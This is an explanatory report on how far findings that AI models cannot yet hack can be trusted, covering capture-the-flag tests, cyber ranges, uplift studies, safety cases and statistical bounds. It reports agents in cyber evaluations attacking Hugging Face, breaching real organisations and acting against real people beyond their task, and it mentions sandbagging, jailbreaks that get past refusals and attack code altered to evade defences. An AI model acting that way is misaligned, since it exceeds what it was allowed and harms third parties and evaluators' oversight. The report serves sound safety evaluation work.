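# Relying on findings that AI cannot yet hack: how long they hold and how to set safety margins

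## What a finding of no dangerous hacking ability is, and who relies on it

A negative finding is a conclusion that an AI system cannot do a specified harmful task, or cannot do it well enough to matter. In computer security, negative findings concern offensive cyber capability, which is the ability to find weaknesses in computer systems, exploit them, or carry out a whole attack. AI developers publish negative findings about their own models, and government institutes and research organisations publish them about models that others have built. In March 2026, for example, Anthropic reported that its model Claude Opus 4.6 had turned flaws in the Firefox browser into working exploits in only two cases, after several hundred attempts.

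Other people act on such results by releasing a model, holding back a warning, or leaving an old machine connected for another year, and meanwhile the models improve. When the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, assessed Anthropic's Mythos Preview in 2026, it noted that the best models two years earlier could barely complete beginner-level cyber tasks. When testers directed Mythos Preview to attack and gave it network access, it carried out multi-stage attacks on vulnerable networks that would have taken human professionals days.

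### Vulnerabilities, exploits and patches

In one definition, NIST, the US standards agency, describes a vulnerability as a known weakness in a system, its security procedures, its internal controls or its implementation that somebody could exploit on purpose or trigger by accident. This covers more than programming mistakes. For example, a help desk that resets a password for any caller also has a vulnerability. Brooklyn College's *Information Security* defines an exploit as a tool, such as a piece of software, that misuses a vulnerability to attack a system. A security patch removes or reduces the vulnerability.

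A patch protects only the people who install it, and many systems go without for years. A shortage of skill among attackers has helped keep those systems safe. In *AI agents put offensive cyber within reach of novices* (2026), Sperisen, Aguirre and colleagues at the research organisation RAND write that attackers with little training, so-called script kiddies, could not exploit even known vulnerabilities unless a better programmer had already written the malicious code. They argue that AI agents now write and run such code on demand. A finding of no dangerous hacking ability amounts to a claim that a given AI system does not yet make up for the missing skill.

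### How evaluators test for hacking ability

The most common test is the capture-the-flag task, a self-contained hacking exercise in which the solver must find a string of characters hidden in the target system. A computer can mark the answer by checking the string. Rodriguez, Popa and colleagues (2025), in *A Framework for Evaluating Emerging Cyberattack Capabilities of AI*, wrote 50 new challenges of roughly this sort at Google DeepMind and gave them to an experimental version of Gemini 2.0 Flash. The model solved both trivial challenges, 6 of 8 easy ones, 4 of 28 medium ones and none of the 12 hard ones. It succeeded in 209 of 1,270 attempts, about 16%. The team concluded that the model lacked the skills for real operations and could neither carry out an attack from end to end nor significantly assist a high-impact one. A complete negative finding, like this one, consists of a set of tasks,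 a count of failures, and an inference from that count to what the model could do in a real attack.

Cyber ranges, simulated networks on which a model has to chain many actions together, come closer to a real intrusion. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* describes two that AISI built, a corporate network that takes 32 steps to compromise and an industrial control system that takes 7. The attacker starts with a foothold inside the network, which nobody defends. The Decoder's *Claude Mythos can autonomously compromise weakly defended enterprise networks end-to-end* reports AISI's caution that success on a range without active defenders or security monitoring does not establish what a model could do against a company that has them.

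Researchers can also run a human uplift study, in which they give some participants an AI model, give others none, and compare how far each group gets. AISI commissioned RAND to run one between September 2025 and January 2026, with 157 participants and models that included OpenAI's GPT-5 and Claude Opus 4.1. In *Investigating the potential use of frontier AI models for offensive cyberattacks*, Aguirre, van Soest and colleagues (2026) report that the uplift on complete attacks was mostly not statistically significant, and that nearly everybody failed the harder attacks with or without AI. But on the easiest attack, AI access raised the completion rate by 18 percentage points among novices and by 5 among technical participants. A finding of "no statistically significant uplift" can therefore still include measured uplift.

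A trial of this kind and an automated test cover different attackers. Goemans, Buhl and colleagues (2024) point out in *Safety case template for frontier AI* that a technically skilled attacker might achieve more by building an automated agent around a model than by chatting with the model.

A scaffold is the software that turns a model into an agent. It supplies tools, a memory, and a loop in which the model acts, reads the result and acts again. Claude Code, which lets a Claude model run commands on a computer, is one example. Evaluators also set a token budget, which limits how much text a model may read and write during one attempt and serves as a proxy for computing effort. A token is a word or part of a word. AISI's standard comparison allows 2.5 million tokens per task.

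Elicitation is the work of getting a model to show the most it can do, and it includes choosing the scaffold and the budget. When AISI raised its budget to 50 million tokens, for instance, it also gave the models a tool that condensed their earlier work so they would not lose track of it. The elicitation gap is the difference between what a test showed and what the same model can do when somebody uses it better. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks* gives the example of a model that succeeds 5% of the time at 2 million tokens and might reach 30% at 50 million.

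Many evaluators summarize the results as a time horizon, which is the length of task, in skilled-human working time, that a model completes at a stated success rate. In *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?*, for example, AISI estimated that Claude Sonnet 4.5 would succeed 80% of the time on tasks that take a human expert 16 minutes. The estimate is for 2.5 million tokens per task, AISI's setup, and tasks like those in its suite, and the 16-minute figure means very little without those conditions. Some of the human times are also estimates, since AISI timed experts on just over a third of the tasks and relied on expert judgement for the others.

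None of these numbers is alarming or reassuring until somebody has set a danger threshold, the level of capability at which stronger protection must be in place. In an example from Goemans and colleagues, a model reaches the threshold when it lets a technical non-expert work as effectively as a cybersecurity apprentice in finding or exploiting vulnerabilities in critical national infrastructure. This threshold specifies both an attacker and a target. *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, from the Washington research institute CSIS, explains that both matter because a skill becomes dangerous when it removes an obstacle between a particular actor and a particular harm, and a state, a criminal group and a novice start with very different resources.

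### Unable, or merely prevented

A system may be safe because it cannot do the harmful thing or because safeguards stop it. Safeguards include training a model to refuse, filtering its output, and limiting who may use it. Goemans and colleagues define inability as "not capable of X, even absent any safeguards", and use "control" for a system that is not capable of X given its existing safeguards. Strictly speaking, a negative finding is only about inability.

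The literature does not always distinguish inability from refusal. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (2026) gives "not capable of causing serious harm, regardless of how it is modified or used" as an example of an argument from a model's intrinsic limits, but under the same heading it also lists training that enforces refusal. A model that refuses a task may still be able to do it. In February 2026 AISI described an automated technique for generating universal jailbreaks, inputs that get past a model's safeguards, which worked against the best-defended systems. Anyone who finds such an input can use whatever ability the refusals were hiding.

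Test results can unintentionally mix a model's lack of ability with the effect of its safeguards. In the RAND trial, half of the participants with AI access had a query refused, and 40% of those participants needed three or more follow-ups. Safeguards may therefore explain some of the missing uplift, and an attacker using an equally capable model without safeguards would not face those refusals.

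The difference matters most for an open-weight model, one whose developer has published its parameters. Anyone can run or modify such a model, and it cannot be recalled. Users can also try to train it to stop refusing requests, and if they succeed, it will be harmless only if it lacks the ability to do harm. In July 2026, AISI found that two open-weight models, DeepSeek V4-Pro and GLM-5.2, performed about as well on cyber tasks as the leading closed models released four to seven months before them.

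A quiet period after a model's release does not prove that the model lacks dangerous hacking ability. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, reports that some people thought Anthropic had exaggerated the danger of Mythos Preview because GPT-5.5 matched it on various cyber benchmarks and no catastrophe followed GPT-5.5's release. Yet GPT-5.5 completed AISI's 32-step cyber range in 3 of 10 attempts. Safeguards, the work of defenders, or attackers' delay in using the model may partly explain why there was no disaster.

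### Who relies on a negative finding

A developer relies on a finding of no dangerous hacking ability when it decides whether to release a model. *Evaluating the Critical Risks of Amazon's Nova Premier* (2025) gives an example of the evidence. To determine whether Nova Premier was safe in this respect, Amazon tested it on sets of security questions and forty public capture-the-flag tasks, counted the share it solved in a single response, and added studies with human experts. A developer can set out its reasoning from evidence to decision in a safety case, which *Safety cases for frontier AI* (Buhl, Sett and colleagues, 2024) describes as an organised, evidence-backed argument that a system is safe enough for the setting in which people will use it.

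If the finding is wrong, the developer has released a dangerous model without the safeguards it would otherwise have required. The developer can still withdraw access if the model runs on its own servers, but Goemans and colleagues warn that harm may occur before monitoring detects it and that companies have strong commercial reasons not to pull a product. A developer that has published the model's weights cannot withdraw access.

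Governments use the same evidence to decide how urgently to warn. AISI tracks how fast AI hacking ability is growing to inform how governments prepare, and it works with the National Cyber Security Centre, which publishes advice to British businesses. If a finding misses a dangerous ability, the government has less time to warn, and every organisation that was waiting for official advice before spending money has less time to prepare.

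The organisation with a weak system is in the worst position of the three. A hospital, for example, may run equipment on software its supplier no longer patches and have to choose between replacing it this year and in three years. It probably did not commission the test and cannot repeat it. While the developer asks what one model can do, the hospital needs to know what every model an attacker could obtain will be able to do until the replacement is running. A sound finding about one model covers a small part of that. The hospital's danger threshold may also be lower, because an old flaw with a published exploit takes less skill to use than a new flaw in a modern browser. If the hospital delays replacement because of a finding that turns out to be wrong, any warning may come too late to replace the equipment before an intrusion.

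### How a negative finding fails

**The test did not represent the real task.** Rodriguez and colleagues found that AI cyber evaluations concentrate on exploiting vulnerabilities and often overlook how a model might help an intruder evade detection or keep access to a system. A model's failure to write exploits is weak evidence that it can't help with these other tasks. But an unrealistic test can still be informative if it is easier than a real attack. A model that cannot get through an undefended network is unlikely to do better against a defended one with the same tools, so failing an easy test can be stronger evidence of inability than failing a hard one, provided the test is easy in the respects that matter to the attacker.

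**The test did not draw out the model's full ability.** A human expert would need roughly 20 hours to complete "The Last Ones", AISI's 32-step cyber range. AISI's *More compute, more capability* reports that no model completed it with a budget below 30 million tokens. An evaluator who had stopped every run at 2.5 million tokens would have correctly recorded only failures, but could have wrongly concluded that the models were incapable of completing the range. The larger budget would not have deterred many attackers. In AISI's earlier experiment with a limit of 50 million tokens, the average run cost around $10. A model might also underperform on purpose, which researchers call sandbagging. Goemans and colleagues judged in 2024 that models at the time were very unlikely to be capable of it.

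After the human trial, RAND gave the same challenges to newer models, Claude Sonnet and Opus 4.6, running in Claude Code. Sperisen and colleagues report that the models solved each one in under an hour with little guidance, for less than $20 in total. They date this capability to April 2026, and RAND published the original trial on May 28, so the negative finding was already out of date when it was published. RAND changed both the models and the scaffold, so the newer models may not account for all of the improvement. The 2025 models might have done far better as agents than they did as chatbots, in which case the trial understated their ability from the start.

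A later, more capable version of a model can have the same name. An early version of Mythos Preview took over the range "The Last Ones" in 3 of 10 attempts. A newer checkpoint (a later saved state of the same model) succeeded in 6 of 10 and also completed the other range, which no model had done before.

### The order of work

Anyone judging a negative finding can check for these failures in order. They first check exactly what the finding claims and whether the tasks represent the attack in question, because statistics can't correct for testing the wrong thing. They then check how much the number of unsolved tasks rules out, since a model that failed twelve tasks might still solve a thirteenth. After that, they have to raise the estimate of the model's ability to allow for better use of the same model, and only then project it forward to allow for new models.

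Reversing those last two steps causes a large error in the forecast. AISI's time horizon for the newest models rises from roughly 2 hours to 14 when the budget goes from 2.5 million to 50 million tokens. A forecast that starts from 2 hours therefore starts almost three doublings too low, and even an accurate growth rate won't correct that.

Once the estimate has been corrected, the user can set a safety margin between the measured capability and the danger threshold. The margin must cover at least the lead time, which is the time needed to put protection in place after someone decides to do so. The margin determines the date of the next test, the events that should bring that test forward and, for the hospital, the year in which the old equipment must be retired.

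## Working out what the assessment claims and whether its tests stand for real attacks

A claim such as "the model poses no serious cyber risk" could refer to attacks by novices or by intelligence services, on a power station or on a dentist's website. Before relying on it, a reader needs to know which attackers and targets the evaluators had in mind, and how they chose test tasks to represent them.

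Goemans and colleagues wrote a safety case template, which they call a cyber inability argument, to help developers justify releasing a model. Developers split the broad claim into narrower ones until each is specific enough for evidence to support it. Someone who receives a finding can work in the other direction, starting from a test score and checking every step between the score and the conclusion.

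### The argument, premise by premise

The assessment's main claim is that the model poses no unacceptable cyber risk. Goemans and colleagues state this without a numerical risk threshold because they think nobody can yet reliably evaluate one for advanced AI. Someone also has to decide, outside the argument, how much risk is acceptable given the model's benefits, so two people can agree about every test result and still disagree about whether the risk is acceptable.

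The developer then divides attacks into conventional ones, which use techniques defenders already understand, and novel ones, which resemble no known attack. Tests can cover only the conventional ones, because nobody can write a task for an attack nobody has thought of. For novel attacks, the developer promises to monitor how people use the model, revise the safety case if something new turns up, and take the model offline in an emergency. The safety case therefore rests partly on this promise rather than on the model's inability, and the promise gives much less protection for an open-weight model.

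For conventional attacks, the developer draws up harmful scenarios, each combining an attacker, a kind of attack and a target. The attackers fall into seven tiers, from a person with no technical training to a well-resourced state. The developer must test at least the easiest scenarios that would do unacceptable harm, on the reasoning that a model that can't help with those is unlikely to help with harder ones. This is plausible, but it assumes that what is easy for people is also easy for models. AISI notes that AI struggles with some tasks people do quickly, but easily completes others people find hard. A model could therefore fail the "easiest" scenario and still help with a harder one.

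The next premise is that the test tasks are good proxies for real attacks. Evaluators can't have a model attack a real water company, so they choose tasks on which they expect performance to track performance in a real attack. They then need a threshold score that corresponds to the skill of some real class of attackers. Finally, they have to run the evaluation without errors and with enough elicitation to match the attacker in the scenario. A state will probably get more out of a model than a novice will, so evaluators need to do more elicitation when the scenario involves a state.

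The argument holds only if all of these premises are true. Goemans and colleagues treat each claim as either true or false, and they suggest that later work should attach probabilities instead. This would help because a reader can be fairly confident of each premise but much less confident that all of them hold. Suppose a reader is 90% confident of each of five things: that the developer found the right scenarios, that monitoring will catch novel attacks in time, that the tasks are good proxies, that the thresholds match real attackers, and that the evaluators ran the tests properly. If the five are independent, the chance that all of them hold is 0.9⁵, or about 59%. If they are not independent, it lies somewhere between 50% and 90%. The conclusion may still be true when a premise is false, so the 59% figure doesn't imply a 41% chance that the model is dangerous.

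### From "cannot help a non-expert" to a test score

The template's example concerns a technical non-expert who wants to attack critical national infrastructure. This is someone like a data analyst or an engineer, with little or no knowledge of security, up to $1,000 to spend and several weeks to work. The next tier up is the cybersecurity apprentice, who has one to three years of professional experience and a similar budget. This tier includes less-skilled hackers for hire. The claim is that the model does not let the non-expert find or exploit vulnerabilities in infrastructure as effectively as the apprentice would.

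To test this, the developer replaces the infrastructure with two sets of capture-the-flag tasks, one on finding vulnerabilities and one on exploiting them. Goemans and colleagues say that to interpret the scores, evaluators need to know how well analysts and apprentices would do on the same tasks with only internet search, and that the best way to find out is to run the experiment.

In an invented example, the set on finding vulnerabilities has 60 tasks. A typical analyst solves 12 and a typical apprentice solves 24, so 24 is the natural threshold. The evaluators lower it to 18 in case they have missed something. The model, running as an agent without human help, solves 15, which is below the threshold. If it also stays below the threshold on the exploitation tasks, the developer concludes that it cannot lift a non-expert to apprentice level.

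However, the claim was about an analyst who has the model, and the score of 15 is for the model alone, so we can't work out from it how many tasks the two would solve together. They would solve 27, more than the apprentice, if they solve entirely different tasks, but only 15 if the analyst's 12 are all among the model's 15. They might also solve more than 27, because the analyst may notice when the model is stuck and redirect it.

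Goemans and colleagues list several ways to run the test. Evaluators can let the model work alone, have a person prompt it and adjust its tools, or run a human uplift study. The developer is supposed to justify its choice for each scenario. An automated score with no human involved is not enough to support a claim about helping non-experts.

The scope of such a claim also depends on the target. The template puts everything that is not critical national infrastructure in a separate category called soft targets. A finding that a model cannot help an analyst attack a power grid doesn't cover a small accountancy firm, which is presumably easier to break into.

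### Weak points that a lower threshold can and cannot fix

Goemans and colleagues use the word "defeater" for a reason why a claim might fail despite the evidence for it. One of several they list is that the developer's scenarios may leave out an attack method, because governments sometimes keep such methods secret. They recommend working with national cybersecurity authorities to reduce this risk.

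Evaluators may also have an incentive to choose tasks that the model does badly on, particularly if there is commercial pressure to release it. A team that tries 200 candidate tasks and keeps the 60 that "discriminate well" could, without falsifying anything, end up with a set that makes the developer's case look stronger than it is. The template's remedy is to have outsiders validate the choice of tasks, or to follow an external standard.

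The human scores are also uncertain. People in a study don't share real attackers' motives or practical constraints, and Goemans and colleagues say that the lack of reliable data on human uplift makes any inability argument less credible. Developers can ask experts to estimate the scores instead, but experts can be badly wrong about how long a test will last, as AISI found at the end of 2026.

Some attackers also know things that the evaluators don't. They may have found a better way to use the model and kept it secret, or, if they work for a state, they may have a private collection of vulnerabilities to train it on. The template's remedy for both problems is a conservative threshold, low enough that some real-world improvement would not make the model dangerous. In the invented example, a model that passes has solved at most 17 tasks, so an attacker would need to get it to solve at least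 seven more to match the apprentice.

A conservative threshold helps when a score somewhat understates what a model can do, but it does very little when the test uses the wrong tasks. If the 60 tasks have nothing to do with how people attack infrastructure, it doesn't matter whether the threshold is 24 or 18. A threshold can also be too conservative to be informative. A threshold of 10 would be below what the analyst manages without any AI, so a model that reached it might still be harmless. The developer would then have to argue that safeguards make the model safe, instead of arguing that it lacks the ability to do harm.

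The template also leaves out the volume of attacks, as its authors acknowledge. It counts a model as dangerous if the model raises an attacker to a higher tier of skill. If a gang of apprentices went from attacking five companies a month to attacking a hundred, it would do much more damage without moving up a tier.

### What the record must state

A reader can check these premises only if the evaluators have recorded what they did, and that record has to stay usable for a long time. *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (2026), a paper on safety cases for advanced AI, points out that in safety-critical industries a safety case covers a system from the start of development until decommissioning. The table lists what a record of a negative finding should contain.

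| Entry | What the record should give | What a reader cannot judge without it |
|---|---|---|
| Claim | The attacker's skill and resources, the kind of attack, and the target | Whether the finding covers the reader's own situation |
| Model | Name, checkpoint, and whether safeguards were on or off | Whether a later version, or one that never refuses, would do better |
| Date | When the tests ran and how recent the targets' security patches were | Which newer models and newly discovered flaws fall outside the finding |
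| Tasks | How many, who chose them and why, and how people scored on them | Whether the tasks stand for the attack or merely suit the model's weaknesses |
| Tools and access | Scaffold, internet access, starting position, and any human help | Whether a real attacker would have more or less to work with |
| Budget | Limits on tokens, time and money per attempt | Whether the model was stuck or had simply run out |
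| Attempts | Runs started, finished and discarded, successes, and how far the failed runs got | How much the failures rule out |
| Checks | Who reviewed the set-up and the transcripts, and whom they work for | Whether anyone without a stake in the result looked for mistakes |

Even some entries that look like routine details can change what a result means. One example is AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026), published in December, which covers tests on a cyber range that simulates a company doing sensitive commercial research. Unlike AISI's earlier ranges, Zero Energy has strong security controls, and its builders did not plant a route for the attacker to find. Two OpenAI models, GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra, solved it in every completed run. An older one, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time, so the same exercise produced a negative finding about that model.

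Two test conditions affect how much GPT-5.6 Sol's failure on AISI's hardest range tells us about its ability to carry out real attacks. Mathur's *OpenAI GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve hardest cybersecurity simulation* reports that a misconfiguration gave the models more initial access to internal systems than AISI had intended. If GPT-5.6 Sol had the same advantage, its failure is stronger evidence of inability than it would have been on the range as designed. But AISI also ran every evaluation without internet access, which a real attacker would have, so in that respect the failure is weaker evidence.

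The count of attempts needs the same care. GPT-6.2 Astra succeeded in all 12 of its runs. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in all 11 runs that finished, and an infrastructure problem cut short a twelfth. Discarding that run hardly matters here, but in a negative finding a discarded run might have been the only success. Evaluators should therefore record why they discarded a run and whether they decided to do so before seeing how it was going.

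Goemans and colleagues recommend that evaluators give independent reviewers a report on their elicitation and the transcripts of their runs. Transcripts of failed runs are particularly useful because they show whether the model lacked a skill, refused, or was stopped by a broken tool.

### Success on an undefended network

AISI's older cyber ranges are easier than real networks because nobody defends them and because, as *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview's cyber capabilities* notes, models face no penalty for actions that would set off security alerts. A real intruder who tried everything as noisily as these models can would risk discovery. AISI therefore limited its conclusion about Mythos Preview to small, weakly defended systems where somebody had already gained access.

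Failure on an easy range is good evidence that a model can't hack, but once models start to pass, evaluators have to build harder ranges, where failure is weaker evidence. For example, GPT-5.6 Sol never solved the harder range Zero Energy, but The Decoder's *Open weight models now match frontier cyber performance* reports that it nearly completed "The Last Ones", AISI's weakly defended corporate network. The failure on Zero Energy might somewhat reassure a company with good security, but the result on "The Last Ones" is more relevant to a company with poor security.

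Even Zero Energy does not closely resemble a well-defended organisation. Help Net Security's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026) reports that the range had automated protection on its machines but no security team and no one, human or AI, to respond to an incident. AISI had turned off one family of Windows security features because they did not work well in the simulation. The network was also small, with no real users, no cloud services and none of the old equipment that builds up in a working organisation. Some of these omissions made the attack easier, but the lack of old equipment probably made it harder, since weaknesses are often found on forgotten machines.

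Peter Haigh, deputy chief technology officer of the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), said the result was not proof that AI could reliably compromise any hardened organisation. Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities* quotes him as saying that the result gave no evidence that a model could evade a capable security team. But he also noted that the simulated network may be more secure than many live ones. He thought it possible, and "perhaps likely", that the newest models could compromise some share of UK company networks by themselves.

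Engadget's *OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cracks UK's hardest cybersecurity test in five hours* reports that AISI had predicted that no model released in 2026 would solve the range. The unintended access at the start may partly explain why the prediction was wrong. Still, the specialists who made it had spent five months building the test, and a safety case relies on the same kind of judgement when it uses expert opinion to show that a task is hard enough.

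### What happens when somebody defends the network

A few researchers have begun to include defenders in their tests. In *Dynamic Cyber Ranges*, Mayoral-Vilches, Sanz-Gómez and colleagues (2026) ran an AI attacker against the same simulated networks with and without AI defenders, which could strengthen the machines, watch for intrusions and respond during the attack. Adding defenders reduced the attacker's success from between 41% and 100% across the scenarios to between 0% and 55%.

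The effect of defence varied widely. On two networks, of 6 and 30 machines, the best defensive arrangement cut the number of flags the attacker captured from all to none. In a simulated military intelligence exercise, the attacker went from taking all 16 machines to taking none. But on a simulated company network, the defender only slowed the attacker by a factor of three and cut the number of compromised machines by 45%. A smaller model in the same role detected the attacker ten times faster but still lost 11 of the 13 machines, the same as with no defender. Among other mistakes, it failed to replace stolen credentials and locked itself out.

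So a defender can detect an attack without stopping it, and tests on a range that only raises alarms wouldn't show the difference. There are also reasons to be cautious about the results. The authors work mostly for a company that sells AI security products and for one that sells cyber ranges. Some of the tests lasted only 60 minutes, and a real intruder could wait longer. In one setup, a single defender had full control of every machine on the network, which few organisations would give an AI agent today. The study still supports the idea that success on an undefended range overstates the danger to a well-defended network, but it doesn't measure how much a typical security team would reduce the attacker's success.

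Automated defences seem to protect less well when no one is monitoring them. In *AgentCyberRange* (2026), an open set of ranges that includes defences on individual machines, AI systems sometimes got past those defences by altering their attack code.

The defended results are mostly irrelevant to a hospital with unpatched equipment and no one watching the network at night. Its situation is closer to the undefended condition, so it should use the undefended results to estimate its risk.

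### What a failed automated test leaves out

Automated tests usually run the model without human help, but real attackers have no reason to do so. Help Net Security notes that even after the Zero Energy tests, AISI had not measured how much the models could help a human attacker. AISI did think that a person steering the agent could improve the results.

*AgentCyberRange* gives some idea of the size of the effect. Its best performer, GPT-5.5 running in OpenAI's Codex software, solved 16.1% of the tasks on breaking into web applications and 31.7% of those on moving further into a network. With more concrete hints, the figures rose to 33.0% and 46.3%. An attacker who knows the field can supply such hints, so the unaided 16.1% should not be taken as a ceiling for skilled attackers. A novice mostly can't, so the gain does not apply equally to every tier of attacker.

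There is much less direct evidence about people attacking with AI help. The most relevant study is the RAND trial of 2025 and early 2026, but its participants used models that are now well behind newer ones. AISI staff also spent two weeks using several models to look for misconfigurations in a staging copy of their own research platform, a defended cloud environment. They found several real problems, including one that would have let an attacker impersonate other users. The staff were experts and knew the platform, so they resembled a skilled insider more than a data analyst with $1,000. Still, the exercise shows that models can help find weaknesses in systems that weren't deliberately built to be vulnerable.

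Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues also cite ARTEMIS, a system of several cooperating AI agents. Its developers tested it on a university network of 8,000 machines, where it outperformed 9 of 10 human participants. This trial used a real network instead of a proxy, although people had agreed to it in advance and staying hidden probably mattered less than it would in a real attack.

Failed tests can also mislead because a real attacker combines the model with other means. When Mythos Preview first failed "Cooling Tower", AISI's simulated industrial control system, AISI warned against concluding that the model could not attack industrial equipment. The model had got stuck in the ordinary office-computing part of the range, so the test gave little evidence of how it would handle the industrial part. An attacker who got through the office network some other way, perhaps with a colleague's help or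 a bought password, would be using the model for a task nobody had tested.

The Decoder reports that AISI's tests on long cyber ranges cannot show whether a model fails because it lacks hacking skill or because it cannot keep a plan going through a long attack. The difference matters for human uplift, because a person who can keep track of a plan but doesn't know how to exploit anything could work well with a model that has the hacking skill but loses track of the plan.

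For this reason, a total score on a cyber range is less informative than where each run ended. If every run stopped at the same step, the reader should ask whether a person or an ordinary tool could have completed that step. If so, the finding applies only to the model working without that help, and the assessment should state this limit.

### Evidence from real attacks

Real incidents provide a partial check on an assessment's claims. A single successful attack using a model can refute the claim that it "cannot" attack a certain kind of target, but a period without incidents is very weak evidence that the claim is true.

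In November 2025 Anthropic reported an espionage campaign in which attackers used its Claude models against real organisations. Human operators directed the campaign, so it is evidence about people and a model working together, which the score of 15 in the invented example did not measure. The campaign happened while Anthropic's safeguards were in place, which shows that attackers can sometimes reach the ability behind them. It can't provide a success rate, because nobody outside the attacking group knows how many similar attempts went undetected or failed.

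In the incidents of summer 2026, by contrast, the models were supposed to be taking tests. In July, OpenAI agents in a cyber evaluation attacked Hugging Face, a working business that hosts AI models and data and had its own security. The attack is therefore strong evidence that skill on cyber ranges can carry over to real targets. It is weaker evidence about what an ordinary criminal could do, since a developer's own agents may have larger budgets and fewer safeguards than the public version of a model.

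Anthropic disclosed in the same month that its models had breached real organisations during misconfigured tests. These cases show that skills from simulated networks carry over to at least some live ones. But the models reached whichever systems the mistake had exposed, and those systems were weak, so the breaches don't show how well the models would do against a strong target that an attacker had chosen for its value.

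AISI reported an incident of its own in August. *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026) says that in a small number of runs, agents in a cyber evaluation took sustained action against real people, beyond the remit of their task. AISI had given the agents internet access to match the tools of a real attacker. The incident tells us more about the agents' dispositions than about their capabilities, but it affects how evaluators can measure capability from now on. AISI paused its highest-risk cyber evaluations and tightened its controls on internet access before resuming. Tighter controls are safer, but they can also remove resources that real attackers have. A model that fails a test under such controls may have failed partly because of them, so the record of the test should describe them.

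By late 2026, the reports from outside the laboratory were no longer mainly about tests that went wrong. The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026) mentions separate AI-assisted attacks on the Canadian government, the European Commission and a UK government department. According to ITPro's *AI could soon operate without human control, Burnham warns*, the NCSC received more reports of AI-assisted attacks in November than in the previous six months combined.

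That is a large increase, but "AI-assisted" is a loose term. It could describe an attacker who used a chatbot to write a convincing email or one whose AI agents carried out most of the intrusion, and the count may have risen partly because investigators had started to look for AI. To judge whether such an incident contradicts a particular negative finding, a reader would need to know which model the attackers used, how much of the work it did, how skilled they were and how well the victim had defended itself. The record of a test should contain largely the same facts, so the reader can compare the two where an investigator publishes them. If a novice has used the model to do what the evaluators said a novice could not do, one of the finding's premises was wrong, and nobody should base further decisions on the finding until someone has worked out which one.

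## How much a run of failed attempts rules out

A model that fails every attempt may still be able to do the task, even if the tasks represent the attack and the evaluators ran them properly. Language models produce different output on each run, so a test with few attempts can easily miss an ability that shows up rarely. Anthropic's Firefox test produced two exploits in several hundred attempts. At that rate, a test of ten attempts would most likely have recorded none.

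Medical researchers have the same problem with side effects. According to *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, when a trial finds no serious side effects, readers should ask how thoroughly the researchers looked, how many patients they studied and for how long. For an AI test, the corresponding questions are how thoroughly the testers elicited the model's abilities and how many attempts the model had.

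### The largest success rate that fits the failures

Let p be the model's chance of succeeding on one attempt at a task. If the attempts are independent, the chance that n of them all fail is (1 − p)^n. The 95% upper bound is the value of p at which this chance is only 5%:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

If a model fails all n independent attempts, the 95% upper bound on its success rate p is the rate at which it would fail n times in a row 5% of the time. When p is small, the bound is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is almost exactly −3. Statisticians call this the rule of three, and it works well for more than about 30 attempts. For 99% confidence, the 3 becomes 4.6.

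After 10 failures in a row, the 95% upper bound on the model's success rate is about 26%, so it might still succeed one time in four. After 300 failures in a row, the bound is about 1%. These are the highest rates that fit the evidence reasonably well, and the true rate could be zero. The calculation doesn't show a 95% probability that the true rate is below the bound, because that probability also depends on what the reader knew beforehand. For example, if a slightly weaker model has already done the task, ten failures shouldn't reassure anyone much.

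Evaluators don't always publish such a bound. *Frontier Capability Assessments* (2025), from the industry body Frontier Model Forum, describes repeated runs with varied prompts as good practice but says only that results "may include" error margins or confidence intervals.

### An attacker who can keep trying

An attacker often needs to succeed only once. If each attempt independently succeeds with probability p, the chance of at least one success in k attempts is 1 − (1 − p)^k. At a success rate of 1%, that chance is about 95% over 300 attempts. At 0.1%, which most people would call a failure, it is about 63% over 1,000 attempts.

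After n failed attempts, the highest success rate per attempt that can't be ruled out at 95% confidence is one that would give n further attempts a 95% chance of at least one success. So a test with 300 failures can't rule out that an attacker who also makes 300 attempts has a 95% chance of getting in.

To show that an attacker is unlikely to succeed, evaluators have to make many more attempts than the attacker will. Showing that the attacker's overall chance is below 5% takes about 58 failures for every attempt the attacker can make (the logarithm of 0.05 divided by the logarithm of 0.95). For an attacker with 100 attempts, that means nearly 6,000 failed runs on one task.

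### When the formulas mislead

Both formulas assume that attempts are independent and have the same chance of success. If a broken tool makes every run fail, 300 failures amount to one observation about the tool and show little about the AI's ability to hack.

Refusals have the same effect. In *Beyond Success Rate*, Kassianik, Nelson and Singer (2026) ran several models three times on each of the 39 capture-the-flag challenges in Cybench, a public set. Claude Fable 5 scored 0 out of 117. The rule of three would put its success rate below 2.6%, but the model refused every time before using any tools, so the result doesn't measure its ability. GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106 times and scored 9.4%, so it solved the challenge in all 11 runs it didn't refuse. The challenges in those runs may have been unusually easy, but 9.4% clearly doesn't measure what the model could do if somebody got past its refusals.

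Dependence between attempts can also help the attacker. An attacker can read a failed transcript, correct the mistake and try again, so later attempts may be more likely to succeed than earlier ones. The version of the repeated-attempts formula in *Efficient Prediction of pass@k Scaling in Large Language Models* (Kazdan, Sullivan and colleagues, 2025) excludes methods in which a model learns from its earlier failures.

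Another mistake is to put an average success rate into the attacker's formula. Suppose a model succeeds in 1% of its attempts across 100 tasks. If it has a 1% chance on every task, it will solve about 95 of them given 300 attempts at each. But if it always solves one task and can never solve the other 99, it will still solve only one. The average is the same in both cases, so a reader needs the results for each task to tell them apart.

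### Why more runs can't replace more tasks

Gemini 2.0 Flash solved none of the 12 hard challenges in Google DeepMind's test. If the team spread its 1,270 attempts evenly over all 50 challenges, the hard ones received about 300. No successes in that many attempts would support an average success rate below about 1% on the hard challenges.

The failed attempts would not support the same claim about a thirteenth challenge. For that, the relevant count is the 12 tasks, which gives an upper bound of 22%. Even if the model could never solve any of the 12, it might be able to solve more than a fifth of similar hard challenges.

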